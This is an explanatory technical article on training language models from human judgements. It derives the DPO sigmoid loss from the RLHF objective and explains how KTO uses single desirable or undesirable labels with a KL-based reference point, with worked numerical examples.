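# Training language models on desirable and undesirable labels with a sigmoid loss and a KL divergence term

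## What is being trained, and on what data?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, good or bad, so they train it further to give responses that suit its users. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

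A simpler family of methods omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of judged responses. Their loss, the number that training lowers, compares the model with a frozen reference model and passes the comparison through an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, DPO, which learns from pairs of responses marked to show which one people preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a loss that needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable. In this method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an estimated Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sets the level above which a response counts as a gain. Both losses take most of their components from RLHF.

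### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a response, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

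$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one from which training started.

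A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product can become too small to represent. For example, 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about $6\times10^{-61}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Taking the logarithm avoids this by turning the product into a sum. The same response then has a log-probability of −138.6 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

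Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models on one response. The log-ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference does, and negative when it makes it less likely. A log-ratio of 0.693 nats corresponds to a doubling. Since the log-ratio is itself a sum over tokens, small changes pile up: a policy that makes each of 200 tokens just 1% likelier makes the whole response about seven times as likely, a log-ratio of 2.0 nats.

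The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Its loss is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the examples, so lowering it raises the probability of the tokens in those responses. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens because the model doesn't need to learn to write prompts. In the standard RLHF recipe, the SFT model then serves as both the starting point for the policy and the frozen reference.

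SFT trains a model to imitate every response in its dataset, so a developer with ten thousand responses that users disliked can only leave them out. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the weakness of pure imitation with a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should represent the misconception, since it may have to correct it, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the topic. They also note that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

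### Comparisons and single labels

For example, the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" might have two responses. Response A is "As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of its sunlit half." Response B is "The Earth's shadow covers part of it", which is wrong. A dataset can record judgements of such responses in either of two formats.

| Format | Prompt | Response | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
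| Paired | Why does the Moon have phases? | A and B | A preferred to B |
| Unpaired | Why does the Moon have phases? | A | desirable |
| Unpaired | How far away is the Moon? | "About 38,000 kilometres." | undesirable |

The last record contains only one answer about the Moon's distance, so nobody had to produce a second one or decide which was better.

Paired records usually keep only which response won, not by how much. Annotators may mark their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce it to a binary signal before they train a reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be correct, only better than the other response. Response B would probably have won against "The Moon burns out once a month". Splitting a pair into one desirable and one undesirable record therefore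 adds a claim that the annotator never made. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs this way in most of their experiments and call the assumption naive. The split also loses information, because two responses that are both labeled desirable are no longer ranked against each other.

The main argument for single labels is that they are easier to collect than comparisons. A comparison requires two responses to the same prompt and a person willing to read both. A user who has already asked a question and read the answer can label it with one click on a thumbs-up button. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary feedback as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Lambert's account of the market for human comparisons makes the claim about cost plausible. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, deliveries may take six weeks, and buyers expect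 to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality.

Products can also collect comparisons, as ChatGPT has at times by showing users two responses and asking them to choose. Automatic checks can supply either format. A program that marks solutions to a maths problem right or wrong produces single labels, and a right solution can then be paired with a wrong one. Still, an ordinary product can record single labels without changing what its users see. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the expectation that a model would learn less from each single label than from a comparison, but that the large number of labels would make up for it.

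### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF turns comparisons into numbers with the help of the sigmoid,

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At zero it equals 0.5; at 1, 2 and 4 it equals 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. It is symmetric, in the sense that $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. The curve is steepest at zero, with a slope of 0.25, and at $z=4$ the slope is down to 0.018. This flattening far from zero, known as saturation, will matter a good deal for the losses, because where the curve is flat a change in the input hardly changes the output.

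The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then the sigmoid of the reward difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1, people choose A about 73% of the time. If the rewards are 102 and 101, they choose A just as often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore rank the responses to a prompt but can't determine a zero point that separates good responses from bad ones. A method that learns from single labels has to get its zero point from something other than comparisons.

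The model is a convenient simplification that real judgements don't always fit. It rules out circular preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common violations, which are that preferences become circular when a different quality decides each comparison, and that annotators with different tastes don't share a single reward.

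To build a reward model, developers typically take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. They fit it to paired data by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred response leads by one point the cost is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the cost is 1.31. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences.

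### Measuring the distance from the reference

The remaining ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_\theta$ | Log-ratio | $\pi_\theta$ × log-ratio |
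|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to 0.040 nats. A single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for $y_3$, but the average over the policy's own responses is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Roughly, this is because the policy most often draws responses whose probability it has raised.

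The KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Averaging the same three log-ratios with the reference's probabilities as weights gives −0.047, and flipping the sign gives the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=0.047$ nats. The two divergences are close here, but they can differ greatly. If the policy's probabilities were 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the divergence from policy to reference would be 0.22 nats and the reverse would be 0.88. As the probability of $y_3$ falls from 0.001 towards zero and that of $y_2$ rises by the same amount, the first divergence levels off below 0.23 nats while the second grows without limit.

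RLHF uses the KL divergence with the policy first, which gives a small penalty when the policy stops producing a response that is common under the reference, and a large one when it often produces a response that is very rare under the reference. For example, a response with probability 0.1 under the policy and one in a million under the reference adds 1.15 nats on its own. Researchers call this direction mode-seeking, because it lets the policy concentrate on a few of the reference's likely responses, and call the reverse direction mode-covering.

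With real text, there are too many possible responses to list, so the usual way to estimate the KL divergence is to sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios. This is slow because the model has to generate each response token by token.

### The objective, online and offline

RLHF puts the pieces together in one objective. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

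where the first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from a dataset $D$, and the KL divergence is an average over the same prompts. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of movement.

The reward term trains the policy to produce responses that people would prefer. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a finite set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a policy trained on reward alone might stop writing grammatically.

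We can see the trade-off in the three-response example by setting the rewards to 1, 0 and −1 and comparing the reference policy, the policy in the table above, and a policy that puts all the probability on $y_1$.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
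| (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −5.93 |

Of the three options, collapsing onto the top response is best when the KL coefficient β is small, staying at the reference is best when β is large, and the modest shift is best in between. Zhao describes the same two extremes for the exact optimum, which stays at the reference as β grows and concentrates on the responses the reward model scores highest as β shrinks towards zero.

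The expectation in this objective is over responses sampled from the current policy, which changes with every update. Training is therefore online. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this process slow, largely because of the sampling, and often unstable.

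Offline training uses a fixed dataset and does not sample from the policy. Each step only computes the probabilities of the stored responses under the policy and the reference policy, which is about as simple as SFT. Training counts as offline whether the responses come from the reference policy itself, as in the basic DPO recipe, or from published outputs of unrelated models. Lambert thinks responses from a closely related model work better, but concedes that the need for them is not well documented.

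If the policy drifts during offline training towards a kind of response that the dataset lacks, it gets no feedback to correct it. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that, to be sure of reaching the best policy, offline methods that learn from comparisons need data covering whatever any policy might generate, while online methods need coverage only of what the best policy would generate.

Offline training also can't estimate the KL divergence directly, because the divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Averaging the log-ratio over stored responses gives a different quantity, which can even have the wrong sign. In the three-response example, responses stored from the reference policy would give an average of −0.047 nats, while the true divergence is 0.040 nats.

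## How does the sigmoid loss learn from comparisons without a reward model?

RLHF fits a reward model and then searches for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a KL penalty. An exact formula gives this best policy for any reward. DPO uses the formula in reverse to treat a policy as the best one for some reward, and fits that reward to the comparisons by adjusting the policy itself.

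### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward minus β times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues begin by dividing it by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

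The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

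Here is the calculation for the earlier example with three responses, with rewards 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1.

| Response | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ | $\pi^*$ | Log-ratio of $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| $y_3$ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z=1.733$, and the logarithm of $Z$ is 0.550. The RLHF objective for this policy is also 0.55, which is higher than the 0.46 of the best policy in the earlier comparison. With real text, the fourth column would have far too many entries to add up.

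### Eliminating the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For $y_1$ in the table, the sum is 0.450 + 0.550 = 1, as it should be. The first term is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$, written $\hat r^*(x,y)$. The second term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt.

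The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we subtract the reward of $y_2$ from that of $y_1$, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with each sign and cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_1)-\hat r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Both implicit rewards come from probabilities that a language model can compute. The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt, as they always do in paired data.

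Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can express any reward a separate reward model could, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by such a constant can't be distinguished from comparisons, and they have the same best policy. Each family of these rewards contains exactly one with the form of β times a log-ratio, so DPO loses nothing by using that one. In the table, the rewards (1, 0, −1) and (0.450, −0.550, −1.550) belong to the same family, and the second set has this form.

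The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Computing it for a pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy being trained and the reference policy. When training starts from the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero, so the loss for every pair starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

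### The gradient and its weight

The gradient tells the training software how to change the parameters. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the frozen reference contributes nothing, so for one pair the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

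Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. The sigmoid in front scales the size of this update. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards favor the wrong response by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they favor the preferred one by a wide margin.

Suppose that, during training on the two answers about the Moon, where A is preferred to B, the log-ratio of A is −2 nats and that of B is +3 nats. The policy has moved the wrong way on both. With β set to 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and 0.3, and their difference is −0.5. According to these rewards, people would prefer A with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378, so the loss is −log 0.378 = 0.974. The weight is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and multiplying it by β gives a gradient of magnitude 0.062 for each log-probability.

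Suppose gradient descent could change the two log-probabilities directly, with a step size of 10. After one update, the log-ratio of A rises by 0.622 to −1.378, and that of B falls by the same amount to 2.378. The difference in implicit reward rises to −0.376, so B is still wrongly ranked above A, but by a smaller margin. The loss drops to 0.898, and the weight for the next step is 0.593.

A real update changes parameters that all responses share, so the two log-ratios rarely move by equal and opposite amounts. The loss depends only on the gap, meaning the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the other one. If A had fallen to −3 and B to 0.755, the gap and the loss would be the same as after the update above, even though A would have become less likely. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of the widely used training library TRL, DPO typically widens the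 gap by suppressing the worse response rather than promoting the better one.

Other gaps give the following values at β = 0.1.

| Gap (nats) | Difference in implicit reward | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Because the loss takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, a pair's weight in the gradient fades only when the policy already ranks the pair correctly. For wrongly ranked pairs, the weight grows towards a maximum of β.

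The weight matters a lot in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, without the weight. A model they trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced one summary that was just the word "girl" followed by "when" over and over. This is plausibly because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so without the weight a model can always improve its score by making the worse response even less likely.

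### What is left of the KL divergence

The DPO loss has no KL term, although it is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. The penalty remains only in the log-ratios, which compare the model with the reference, and in the constant β. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model.

β still limits movement, by setting how large a gap satisfies a given preference. Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss is then lowest when the gap is 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as it does in RLHF.

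This argument assumes that the dataset reflects the 73% preference. Most datasets contain each pair only once, with one winner, so the preference looks unanimous. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that minimizing this loss pushes the gap toward infinity when the data can be perfectly separated into winners and losers. Saturation slows this growth but never stops it. Raheja and Pochhi add that the policy can drift from the reference because DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during the optimization that leads to it.

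Even so, the first results suggested that omitting the term did little harm. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They measured the reward and KL divergence of policies from 22 training runs across several methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, and beat PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. Conditions were favourable, since the classifier labelled the pairs without human inconsistency and the responses came from the SFT model. They also tested a model of 6 billion parameters on a harder task, summarising Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 57% for PPO's. The margin over PPO is modest, but DPO needed almost no tuning of β and no reward model.

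### Why libraries call it "sigmoid"

DPO treats learning from comparisons as a classification problem, with no separate reward model. The input is a pair of responses, the prediction is which one people preferred, and the sigmoid turns the gap between the responses' scores into a probability. Most other classification losses would work here too. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls DPO's loss "sigmoid-norm" to distinguish it from a version with the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The "norm" refers to dividing by the reference model's probabilities.

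Training libraries adopted the shorter name, "sigmoid". An early version of Hugging Face's documentation listed two losses, "sigmoid" and "hinge", with "sigmoid" as the default. The current version lists more than a dozen and keeps that default. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* also uses the word. The name is slightly imprecise, because the loss is the negative logarithm of a sigmoid, which textbooks call the logistic loss. Anyone who reads both the papers and the code may also be confused by "sigmoid_norm" in TRL, which now means a different loss that divides by the length of the response.

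Code from the chip company Cerebras has the three best-known versions side by side. With $h$ for the gap, they are:

| Name in the code | Loss for one pair | h = −5 | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| hinge | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ipo | $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 100 | 0 | 25 | 225 |

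The numbers are for β = 0.1. The losses have different scales, so only the shape along each row matters. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The hinge loss reaches zero at 10 nats, after which the pair has no effect on training. The squared loss, from Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), is lowest at 5 nats and pushes larger gaps back down, which directly prevents the gap from growing without limit on unanimous data.

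An earlier version of the hinge loss, in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), compares the log-probabilities of the two responses without a reference model. A second term trains the model to imitate good responses, to keep it close to the SFT model. The squared loss also has more than one form. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the same target as the Cerebras code, with a constant τ in the role of β, while Tang and colleagues write the loss as $(\beta h-1)^2$, whose target is twice as large. A value of β that works well for one loss or library may therefore work poorly for another.

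The choice between the three variants seems to matter less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues found that, once β was tuned for each, the variants reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the smooth weight with full weight for pairs below a chosen margin and zero for the rest. By step 400 of training, 58% of the pairs had zero weight, yet the resulting models did about as well as those trained with a sigmoid. RePO has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, so it doesn't test DPO itself, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from not training further on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

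### The obstacle for single responses

All of these losses depend on the cancellation of $Z(x)$. With a single response there is nothing to subtract, and the reward remains

$$r(x,y)=\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

even if the policy is already the best one.

The unknown term can't simply be dropped. If every response to an easy question has reward 2 and every response to a hard one has reward −2, then $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 2 for the easy question and −2 for the hard one. The best policy equals the reference on both, so every implicit reward is zero. Users would probably label the responses to the easy question desirable and those to the hard one undesirable, even though their implicit rewards are identical.

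Computing $Z(x)$ is also impractical. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference policy, and estimating it from samples requires a reward for each one, which a dataset of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels doesn't provide. Even with a good reward model, the estimate would be unreliable because of the exponential. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000, so a few extremely rare responses dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples for a single prompt.

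A loss for unpaired data therefore needs a substitute for $\beta\log Z(x)$. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict this term from the prompt. KTO avoids the second model by comparing each log-ratio with an estimated KL divergence.

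## How can the loss use a single desirable or undesirable label?

The loss in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization compares a response's log-ratio with a reference point, so it doesn't need a second response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. For example, a pay rise of $1,000 can disappoint someone who expected $3,000.

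### The value of gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that the subjective value of money is normally concave for gains, commonly convex for losses, and generally steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula to this shape. With their median estimates it is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

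where $x$ is the gain or loss in dollars, measured from the reference point.

A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. The factor of 2.25, written λ, expresses loss aversion. The exponent of 0.88, written α, expresses diminishing sensitivity, so gaining a second $100 adds only 48.4.

Diminishing sensitivity makes a person with this value function risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, both measured from the reference point. A sure gain of $100 is worth more than half the value of $200 (57.5 against 53.0), so the person takes it over a coin flip for $200. A sure loss of $100 is worse than half the value of losing $200 (−129.5 against −119.1), so the person prefers a coin flip between losing $200 and losing nothing. This calculation leaves out another part of the theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones.

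The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. In one set of questions, the median student would accept a chance of losing $100 only if there was an equal chance of winning at least $202. The choices were hypothetical and each student received a flat fee of $25, but Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which real payoffs made little difference.

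### From dollars to nats

KTO replaces the dollar amount with $z$, the response's log-ratio minus the reference point $z_0$. The reference point is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, estimated from each batch of examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also replace the power function with a sigmoid, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The slope of $x^{0.88}$ is $0.88\,x^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. When training starts from the reference policy, every example is at $x = 0$, because every log-ratio is zero and so is the KL divergence. The sigmoid has a finite slope everywhere and, like the power function, is convex below zero and concave above it.

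The sigmoid only loosely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's function, which is nearly a straight line with a bend at zero. The slope of their function 40 units above the reference point is still 64% of its slope at 1 unit, compared with 7% for $\sigma(\beta z)$ with β = 0.1. The sigmoid eventually levels off completely, and the constant β determines how soon. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore describe β as the degree of risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses.

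The loss for one example depends on its label:

$$\text{desirable:}\quad \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta z)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{undesirable:}\quad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(-\beta z)\big]=\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z)$$

The positive constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable labels, and both equal 1 by default. Lowering the loss pushes the log-ratio of a desirable response above $z_0$ and that of an undesirable response below it.

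Suppose β = 0.1, $z_0=1$, both weights are 1, and the policy's log-ratio for a response is 4 nats. Then $z=4-1=3$ and $\sigma(\beta z)=\sigma(0.3)=0.574$. The loss is 0.426 if a user marked the response desirable and 0.574 if they marked it undesirable.

The current version of the KTO paper defines the loss as $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the example's label and $v$ is the weighted sigmoid. The first term keeps the loss from becoming negative but has no effect on training. An earlier draft put the weights in a separate function, so older descriptions of the same loss can look different.

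Some descriptions give a different formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does not multiply the reference point by β, writing $\sigma(\beta\times\text{log-ratio}-z_{\text{ref}})$, and describes $z_{\text{ref}}$ as the expected KL divergence. In the example above, this would give $\sigma(0.4-1)=\sigma(-0.6)$, so a log-ratio of 4 nats would count as a loss although it is well above the KL divergence of 1. The formula is correct only if $z_{\text{ref}}$ already includes the factor β.

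### The two weights and loss aversion

KTO weights each response by its label, whereas in prospect theory λ multiplies every outcome below the reference point. A desirable response has weight $\lambda_D$ whether its log-ratio is above or below the reference point $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by arguing that, by the end of training, all desirable responses should lie above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it. Until then, a response's label may not match its side of the reference point. As future work, they suggest giving a desirable response more weight while it is still below the reference point.

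The default weights also include no loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that KTO should give a thumbs-down a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly, but it lists 1 as the default for both $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. With those values, a desirable and an undesirable response at the same distance from $z_0$ produce gradients of the same size. A developer who wants loss aversion has to set $\lambda_U$ higher than $\lambda_D$. In practice, developers more often use the weights to balance a dataset that has many more labels of one kind than the other.

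### The gradient

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. The training software treats $z_0$ as a fixed number during each update, so only $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ contributes to the gradient, as in DPO. For a desirable response, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta z)\big]=-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

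For an undesirable response, the sign is positive and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. Training therefore raises the log-probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The size of the push is

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big).$$

This weight has two sigmoid factors, while DPO's has one. The factor $1-\sigma(\beta z)$ shrinks when the log-ratio is far above the reference point, and $\sigma(\beta z)$ shrinks when it is far below. The weight is therefore largest at the reference point, where it equals λβ/4.

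The following table gives values for a desirable response, again with β = 0.1, $z_0=1$ and $\lambda_D=1$. The last column shows the weight for a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, the form DPO uses for pairs.

| Log-ratio (nats) | βz | KTO loss | KTO weight | Weight with −log σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −4.1 | 0.984 | 0.0016 | 0.098 |
| −19 | −2.0 | 0.881 | 0.0105 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.050 |
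| 4 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.0244 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 0.020 | 0.0019 | 0.002 |

The two losses treat the response at 40 nats almost identically, since neither produces much further learning from it. They differ by a factor of about 60 on the response at −40 nats, which the user liked and the policy has made far less likely.

### What saturation does to hard examples

A 200-token response reaches a log-ratio of −40 nats if the policy makes each token only 18% less likely than the reference does. Suppose, as in the DPO example, that gradient descent could change the log-probability directly with a step size of 10. If $z_0$ stayed at 1, KTO would need roughly 690 updates to bring this response up to the reference point, while $-\log\sigma$ would need about 50.

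Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a general proposition that an example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as $z$ goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. They suggest that this may be "a blessing in disguise". A response with a very low log-ratio may have been marked desirable by mistake, and a loss that kept raising its probability would fit the mistake. But the loss treats a correct label that is hard to learn the same way as a wrong one, so the model will underfit if the hard examples contain something it needs. Likewise, KTO barely lowers the probability of an undesirable response whose log-ratio has reached 40 nats.

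Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest reducing underfitting with a lower β and more passes over the data. The KTO weight falls to half of its maximum when βz is about 1.76 in either direction, which is 3.5 nats from the reference point at β = 0.5, 17.6 nats at β = 0.1 and 176 nats at β = 0.01. A low β therefore keeps nearly all examples active, though each has a smaller weight.

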